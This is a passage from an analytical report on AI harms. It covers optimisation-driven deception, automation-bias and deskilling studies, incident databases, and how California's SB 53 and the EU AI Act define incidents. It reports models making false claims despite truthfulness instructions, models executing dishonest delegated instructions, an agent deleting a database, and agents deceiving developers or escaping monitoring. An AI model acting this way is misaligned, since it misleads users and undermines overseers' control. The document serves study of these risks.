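|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger share of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This is close to what Christiano predicted for goals that are easy to measure. A model can get better at selling by describing a product truthfully or by inventing a feature. The percentages are relative increases, so the size of the change depends on the starting rate. The largest increase, 188.6 per cent, nearly triples the amount of disinformation, which would take it from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 in 100 to about 58.

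The models made false claims even when El and Zou had explicitly told them to stay truthful. This makes the experiment harder to classify. No one wanted the false claims, and the tuning rewarded them only by accident, which suggests a mistake. But a model that recognised a claim as false and made it anyway, despite the instruction, would be acting knowingly, and the false claims alone do not show whether this happened.

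It is also uncertain whether competition caused the dishonesty, since a monopolist who tuned a model for sales might also end up with a dishonest one. But competition gives a company a reason to keep using the dishonest model, because it would lose customers to rivals if it went back to the honest version and they did not. The teams described by Armstrong and colleagues cut safety for the same reason.

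Real advertisers also have to deal with refunds, lawsuits and their own reputations, which a simulated audience can't reproduce. El and Zou's experiment shows that tuning a model for an audience can make it less truthful, and Calvano's shows that programs can learn to keep prices high. Neither can show how often this happens in real markets, and more runs of the same simulation would not help. To measure that, researchers would need records of which companies tuned their models this way and when, and of what changed at similar companies that did not. Assad and colleagues had comparable records for petrol.

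## Trials and field studies of people who hand work to AI

Nobody checked the prices in the simulated markets before they took effect, but most organisations that hand work to AI promise that a person will check it, such as a doctor who confirms the diagnosis or an engineer who reads the code. How much protection this gives depends on how people behave once AI has done the first draft. They may check less carefully, lose the skills that checking requires, feel less responsible for the result, or let the AI decide questions they would once have thought through themselves. Researchers have studied all four effects, but the quality of the evidence varies widely.

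### Doctors with faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. A random half received ChatGPT's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

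*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who were given unaltered suggestions from a language model with doctors whose suggestions contained errors in three of six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The doctors did not have to look at the suggestions, but about 70 per cent did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

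This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The trial was small, and its doctors received bad advice in half their cases, probably far more often than they would from ChatGPT itself. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice helped them a great deal, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

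Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
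|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

### Why a second look is weaker than a second opinion

Suppose an AI system misreads 10 of every 100 scans, and a radiologist who works separately misreads 20. The clinic re-examines every scan they disagree on. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 2 scans in 100, and the clinic should catch the AI's other 8 mistakes.

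Now suppose the clinic shows the radiologist the AI's answer first, and the radiologist goes wrong as often as Dratsch's did when the suggestion was wrong:

| Who checks the AI | AI errors that get through, per 100 scans |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| A radiologist who has not seen the AI's answer | 2 |
| A very experienced radiologist who has seen it | about 5.5 |
| An inexperienced radiologist who has seen it | about 8 |

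The numbers are only illustrative, because Dratsch's rating scale has more grades than right and wrong. But a person who has just read the AI's answer no longer judges independently of it, so the problem is the same as with Gorbett and colleagues' pairs of AI checkers.

A truly separate reading takes as much labour as doing the job without AI, which is the labour the clinic hoped to save, plus the time to settle disagreements. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that organisations can get the promised gains from general-purpose AI only to the extent that they relax human oversight. This is a fair description of jobs where checking properly means redoing the analysis, but it is a little too strong as a general claim, because a person can sometimes check an answer much faster than they could produce it.

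People also defer to other people. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. The second reader found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it. The odds of the radiologists overturning a wrong first reading were roughly twice as high when it came from the AI, mostly because they dismissed its false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was a person or an AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent.

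So automation bias is not inevitable, at least among radiologists who know that researchers are watching. But the study's conditions were favourable, because 85 of the 220 women had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in ordinary screening, where a radiologist may go all day without finding anything to correct.

Several remedies try to make people's judgement more independent of the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that organisations audit a sample of the cases where the two agreed. Telling people which answers to distrust takes less work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors, chosen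 at random, also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

That result is encouraging, but planted errors are an easy test for such a light. The researchers invented the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer. When that happens, the light could turn green for a mistake and give the doctor another reason to believe it.

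### Losing a skill and never learning it

A reviewer who wants to disagree with a machine must know the work well enough to do so. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether experts lose that ability. They studied four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. From then on, the clinics used the AI on some days and not on others.

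Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, the type of polyp that matters most in these examinations, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

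This result comes from an observational before-and-after comparison, although the clinics belonged to a randomised trial. The trial randomised which later patients had AI, but not when the clinics adopted it, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who commented for Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought this increased workload could be the cause. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, added that the study had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

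The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. However, the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second possibility would explain much of the original drop without any loss of skill.

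A larger Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
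| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. This study was not randomised either. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones could have improved through up to two years of ordinary practice. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

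Both findings could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have grown used to having AI point things out, and recovered once it was gone. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a lost skill, but it would still harm patients on a day when the system was down.

Learning is easier to test by experiment. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 52 programmers who had never used the Python library Trio. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. A random half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

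The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all of them finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, differences in talent or experience are unlikely to explain the lower scores.

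Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked the AI one or two questions, then gradually handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
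| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

This part of the study is again observational. People chose their own way of working, so a curious programmer might both ask better questions and do better on any quiz. The groups are also tiny. The main result comes from a single hour with an unfamiliar tool, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or that the slower learners would still be behind after a month on the job.

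Other experiments have found both gains and losses in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week. The paper also reports trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance lowered later unaided performance. In both, as in Shen and Tamkin's recordings, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than people who asked for the answer. The effect on skill seems to depend more on what people ask for than on whether they have AI, and a deadline encourages them to ask for the answer.

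### Cheating at one remove

A person who hands over a task may also feel less responsible for how it gets done. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and received more money when a higher number was reported. Some reported the number themselves and others had a machine report it.

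About 95 per cent of people were honest when they did the reporting. With a machine, it depended on how they gave their instructions:

- Some wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". About three-quarters of them stayed honest.
- Some chose examples for the machine to learn from, and more of these people cheated.
- Some set a general goal, anywhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit. Only 12 to 16 per cent stayed honest.

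Turning a dial towards profit earns someone the same money as writing the rule "if the die shows 3, report 6", but only the rule makes them spell out the lie. The pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to, so the explanation isn't simply that dishonest people prefer machines.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. People did not always ask the model to cheat more than the human. But the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly banning cheating at that particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

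The stakes were small and only the researchers lost anything, so the percentages will not carry over to tax returns or insurance claims. The comparison between types of instruction probably will, because it covers the same sort of choice under the same incentives. It also shows a weakness in sorting harm by intent. A manager who tells a sales agent to maximise revenue and prefers not to know how may be guilty of misuse, recklessness or only a careless instruction, and the written record would be the same in all three cases. Fish and colleagues also gave their pricing agents profit as the main goal and no instruction to collude.

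### Judgement in everyday conversations

Much delegation happens outside work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. Most of the research took place at Anthropic, and one co-author, Raymond Douglas, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for three patterns:

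- A conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, for example by confirming that strangers are persecuting them.
- A person could hand over a moral judgement, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- A person could hand over an action that expresses their values, for example by sending an intimate message that Claude wrote.

Language models labelled the 1.5 million conversations using an Anthropic tool called Clio, because there were too many for people to read and privacy rules would have forbidden it. A model rated how strongly each conversation showed each pattern, up to "severe". Clio then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study the groups without seeing the chats.

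Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, which the researchers treated as making harm more likely, not as harm in itself. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 400,000 conversations a week.

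These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers saw single conversations and usually could not tell what people did next. Some users, however, had sent messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". The ratings also came from a language model, which will miss some cases if it shares blind spots with the model that held the conversation.

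Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, although this may only mean that different people were sending ratings. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings would unintentionally reward the behaviour, much as El and Zou rewarded false advertising. People may also sincerely want to be told what to do, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't always harmful.

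### Whether review keeps pace

An August 2026 study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude and its programming tool found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). The most extensive delegation on record is probably inside the AI companies. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), citing a securities filing, reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) covers the company's estimate that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

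Writing code is different from deciding what to build, so the first figure overstates how much control has moved. The volume of code is more worrying, because each engineer now contributes over 45 times as much per day as in 2024. If an engineer used to spend half an hour a day reading colleagues' code, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take more than 22 hours. People must therefore be reading faster, reading only part of the code, or leaving some of the reading to machines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not believe in August that AI had doubled the speed of its research. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but a reviewer might have to check each one.

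How much it matters that people read less of the code depends on how good the code is. A report by Anthropic, quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, rates Claude's code as "somewhat worse" than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. Even at equal quality, many times more code means more faults in total unless review improves too. In a test of research judgement described in the same report, Claude chose a better next step than a human researcher 64 per cent of the time. But the test used moments just before the researcher had taken a wrong turn, which made it easier for Claude to do better.

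AI can take over some of the checking. The news site Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic found an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers had missed. This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, but it does not show how many problems both kinds of reviewer would miss.

Medicine offers better-controlled evidence in favour of delegation. Zhou summarises a review of 44 randomised trials, which found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent of those without it. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually noticed these, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with the model than without it.

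Human review can also make the results of a good AI system worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model either rejected good advice or asked for it less skilfully than the researchers did. If that is typical, requiring a person to approve every answer could cause more deaths than it prevents. Trials that plant errors in the advice would not reveal this, because they only measure the harm from trusting the advice too much.

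AI reviewers can also leave work unchecked. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed financial briefs drafted by another AI and could look up each figure at a small stated cost. It caught every planted error in the figures it looked up. But in almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, switching between the two at about the error rate where checking became worth the cost. Telling such a reviewer that errors are rare can therefore lead it to stop checking.

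Adding a second model doesn't reveal what the customer wanted either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a reviewer model from another company reduces shared errors, but that without a written specification the reviewer still only compares code with code. The online shop's second approver would have had this problem. A rule written beforehand, such as "never delete an account that has placed an order", would have given a person or a machine something independent to check the command against.

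## What the incident databases show

Trials that measure how often doctors accept a planted error don't show how often AI harms people in ordinary use. To study that, researchers use incident databases, which collect events where an AI system contributed to harm or, by some definitions, nearly did. The databases include events of every kind, so they are the obvious place to test whether most harm comes from misuse and rogue AI.

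### Three ways of keeping count

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit news reports through a web form, and editors decide whether the reports describe an incident. An event qualifies if someone alleges that an AI system contributed to harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Self-driving cars that run red lights without hitting anyone therefore count. Editors file all reports about the same event under one incident number. The database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded it on 10 March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights*.

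The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated this work. Software for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles in many languages, and AI sorts the events they describe. The monitor classes an event as an incident if it caused harm and as a hazard if it plausibly could. One entry lists Anthropic's own warning about existential risks from its AI as a hazard. By November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

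The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to label each incident, based on the reports there, with a main cause, an intent, a type of risk and the severity of the harm.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. The yearly total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month, a rate of almost 4,000 a year. Both counts are rising steeply, but they differ by a factor of about ten, so neither can be treated as a complete count.

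The figure for 2026 is only partial. In mid-November the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1828, and editors had added 467 numbers since the start of February. Many of those events happened before 2026, because the editors also search past years. Of the first 122 incidents listed for May to July in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), 72 have dates in 2026. At that rate, the 467 would include about 275 events from 2026, and editors will probably keep adding events from that year for years.

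Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and heavier news coverage. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The Stanford report also includes a survey of business leaders, which does not depend on the press. The share of their organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but the share of those with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. This suggests that affected organisations had incidents more often, though the survey relies on companies' accounts of themselves.

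### What the labels show about intent

In July 2026, a page of the AI Incident Database gave these totals for the 988 incidents that had MIT's labels:

| | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Main cause | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |

"Unintentional" means the harm was an unexpected result of pursuing some goal. This definition is close to the test in the first section, so the 57 per cent is fairly direct evidence that most of these incidents were not deliberate.

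The figures for main cause are easier to misread, because "AI" means only that the harm came from something the system did, such as producing harmful content, whether or not it had evidence that anyone objected. At least 127 incidents must have both the "AI" and the "intentional" label, because only 289 have any other main cause. Many of these are probably deepfakes, in which a person used a program to make a picture intended to cause harm.

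They are unlikely to be rogue AI, because MIT's labels for types of risk leave very little room for it:

| Type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |
| All others | 40 |

Incidents in which an AI system pursues its own goals against people's wishes belong in the category "safety, failures and limitations". Of the 261 incidents in that category, 253 are labelled "lack of capability or robustness", which means that the system did not work reliably enough. At most eight incidents, less than 1 per cent of the 988, can involve an AI pursuing its own goals. Those eight also include any incidents involving dangerous capabilities, opaque decisions or the welfare of AI systems.

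This limit is approximate because each incident is listed under only one type of risk, so a rogue AI that committed fraud might appear under misuse. MIT's definition of an AI pursuing its own goals is also broader than rogue AI. It includes systems that learned to exploit a flaw in their training and may have no information that people object.

Misuse accounts for 29 per cent of the incidents when they are classified by type of risk. Classifying them by intent puts the figure at up to 42 per cent, but that includes cases such as a system someone designed to be biased. Either way, misuse and rogue AI together make up less than half of the labelled incidents.

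The rest are not necessarily organisational accidents, because each incident is labelled with only one main cause. The Uber crash of 2018 would probably be labelled an unintentional failure with AI as the main cause, which leaves out the engineers who switched off the emergency brake. Richards and colleagues describe a study of that crash by Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published detailed reports, which do not exist for most incidents in the database.

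The labels also cover few, if any, events from 2026. The 988 labels probably stop in spring 2025, because the database published the researcher Simon Mylius's account of the automatic labelling on 14 April 2025, five weeks after Richards and colleagues counted 962 incidents. By the end of July 2026 the newest incident was number 1618, so nearly two in five incidents had no label on the page.

That gap matters most for rogue AI. OpenAI alone disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September 2026 (Last Week in AI, 2026, *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots*). Misalignment is broader than rogue AI, but nine is already more than the older labels could contain. The near absence of rogue AI in the data up to 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the agents of 2026.

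### The growing share of misuse

The newer labels on MIT's own site give less support to the view that most harm is unintended. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share with a human as the main cause. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also grew each year, while the share involving lack of capability or robustness shrank. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

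The MIT AI Risk Repository now classes about half of all incidents in its dataset as intentional, up from 42 per cent on the older page. This implies a large shift among recent incidents. If the database had grown from 988 incidents to 1,600 and the old labels still stood, about 63 per cent of the new incidents would have to be intentional to bring the overall share up to half.

Atherton, who edits the database, sorts new incidents by theme without using MIT's labels. Of the 148 added from May to July 2026, 27 involved scams and impersonation, 25 involved political influence campaigns and 12 involved synthetic sexual abuse. These three kinds of harm, which are mostly deliberate, make up 43 per cent of the batch, excluding any hacking. They made up 45 per cent of the 109 incidents in Atherton's roundup for February to April. In that roundup, Atherton also separates seven failures of AI agents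 and coding tools at ordinary work, such as deleting a company's database, from five cases of hacking and other malicious use.

Hacking is probably more common than these lists suggest, since people looking specifically for it have found many more cases. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* counts reported cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, or credibly may have. It lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, though it treats the use of AI as confirmed in only about half of all its cases. Of the 283 misuse incidents on the older MIT page, 277 are fraud or influence campaigns, so at most six involve cyberattacks or weapons.

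Mistakes can become more common even as misuse makes up a growing share of incidents. If the intentional share had risen from 50 per cent in 2024 to 60 per cent in 2025, the number of unintentional incidents would still have grown from about 117 to 145. The trend does support taking misuse seriously as a main source of harm, but it does not support the same conclusion about deliberate rebellion, because the growth comes largely from fraud.

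All of MIT's trends depend on labels from a language model. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check in which two reviewers labelled ten incidents separately and then agreed on answers, which the researchers compared with the labels from eight models. For cause, intent and timing, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the reviewers had first matched each other. But the models and the reviewers used the same news reports, so if a reporter mistook a deliberate act for an accident, both groups would probably repeat the error.

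Severity was much harder to judge. The two reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This seriously weakens tests of the two-way split, because the labels cannot yet reliably separate trivial mistakes from grave ones.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

News organisations prefer surprising or controversial stories, and only a small fraction of what they publish about AI harm reaches the database. Richards and colleagues point out that nearly all the reports in the database are in English and that a handful of people have submitted hundreds each. One of these submitters said they stopped working on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

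One editor's search can also change the totals. After reading about faked videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and Kosovo became a large cluster in the May to July batch. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm happens. The rise in fraud could also partly reflect which incidents get reported, since the press is more likely to cover a deepfake of a famous actor than a faulty stock forecast.

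AI companies know of far more events than the press does. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) notes that most were not known to have caused harm in the real world. Even 10,000 would be more than five times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. No one has published how many of the episodes involved a model that knew it was breaking the rules, so they could support either side of the debate over whether such behavior is deliberate.

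Records of near misses would be especially useful for testing the theories about reliability and drift, since both make predictions about them. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find no widely adopted system for reporting near misses with AI, although other hazardous industries have them. Automatic monitoring inside companies doesn't replace such a system. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

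Even when the press reports a harm, it can be unclear what counts as one incident. One incident on Atherton's list for May to July involved a couple in Florida whom scammers tricked with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. Another involved more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

Paeth and colleagues discuss a harder case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process. The end of the harm is also hard to date, because many of the children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and the choice would change any trend in the number of incidents.

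Slow or widely spread harm may produce no event to record. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* applies to single incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. The MIT tracker has no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. Only five of the 148 incidents in Atherton's May to July list concern prices, employment or similar economic harm. One is an allegation that a pricing company helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices.

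That allegation gave the editors a company and a date, but drivers at German petrol stations could not have noticed the effect of pricing software on the price of fuel, and applicants rejected by several employers would not know that the employers shared a model. A database built from news reports would therefore contain few cases of gradual disempowerment or correlated failure, whether they were common or rare. The low numbers are not evidence for or against the importance of these harms.

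### Who answers for the harm

The database can also show what people do after an incident. Richards and colleagues studied whom the public, lawmakers and companies held responsible, expecting that a known culprit would make accountability easier. Their results suggest the reverse:

| | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| The same organisation built and used the system | 45% | 33% |
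| Nobody knows who built or used it | 9.4% | 29% |

About 80 per cent of the incidents with no known maker or user involved deepfakes. In one, students at a New Jersey school shared fake nude images of classmates. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and people called for new laws. Tesla crashes and failures on social media drew proportionately fewer responses, even though it was obvious which companies to blame.

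The database's editors meant the "response" tag for statements from the organisations responsible, but Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the reports with that tag were something else, such as a victim's reaction or a quotation that a journalist had obtained. When companies did comment through journalists, they often blamed someone else. After a hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust the program. Only five reports contained an official statement that a company had volunteered, and none of those statements explained what the company would do differently.

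These comparisons rest on 48 incidents, and editors chose which reports to tag, so the percentages are uncertain. Still, deliberate harm seems to attract more public anger than negligent harm, even when there is nobody to direct that anger at. In several of the cases where companies were held accountable, the pressure came from courts or existing laws on trade and data. Whether the law treats an event as an incident therefore affects how much anyone learns from it.

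### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes actual harm.
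- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

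The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline is two days for infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for anything else. Intent makes no difference, so a mistake counts if the harm is serious enough.

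Applied to some examples, mostly from earlier sections, the two definitions would probably work like this:

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deceives its developer to escape monitoring but harms nobody | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights but harms nobody | No | No |
| Ordering programs cause an antibiotic shortage and a patient dies | No | Yes, if someone traces the death to the programs |
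| A coding agent deletes 4,000 customer accounts | No | Only if this is serious harm to property |
| Several employers' models reject the same applicants | No | Only if this breaches laws on fundamental rights |
| Pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement | No | Probably not |
| A robotaxi stops on railway tracks and the passenger gets out in time | No | No |

California's definition of an incident would miss most of the harm that nobody intends. Of the four kinds it covers, catastrophic harm could in principle come from a mistake, but the other three concern tampering or theft, loss of control, and deception. California's reports would therefore mostly describe misuse and possible rogue AI, and a reader who forgot how the law had selected them could conclude that little else goes wrong.

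The EU definition is much better suited to unintended harm, but it only works if someone connects the harm to the system. In the antibiotic shortage, each hospital group would see that its program had ordered correctly, and the patient might have died at a clinic that used no AI. The EU would also receive no report of a model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone, although such deception is the clearest early sign of a rogue AI and California does ask for reports of it.

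Regulators do not have to wait for companies to report. Linford (2026), in *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents*, reports that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first requests under the AI Act in October 2026, about AI agents that had escaped. Linford adds that a forensic reconstruction had traced one escape to a misconfigured server.

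## Official investigations of earlier automated systems

Reporters cannot order a company or government department to hand over its records, so news stories often leave out why a system ran the way it did. Some official investigators have that power. The royal commission on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used computers to recover welfare payments, issued 180 notices demanding records, and the government produced more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

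Robodebt is an example of delegation, because a department stopped having its staff check debts before it demanded the money. The Flash Crash of 2010 came from trading programs that reacted to one another. The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 followed a company's decisions about how to test a self-driving car. Only the car used machine learning, and all three cases predate current AI systems, so they are evidence of how organisations handle automation, not of what current AI systems do. Governments also tend to order such inquiries only after widely noticed harm, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is.

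### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

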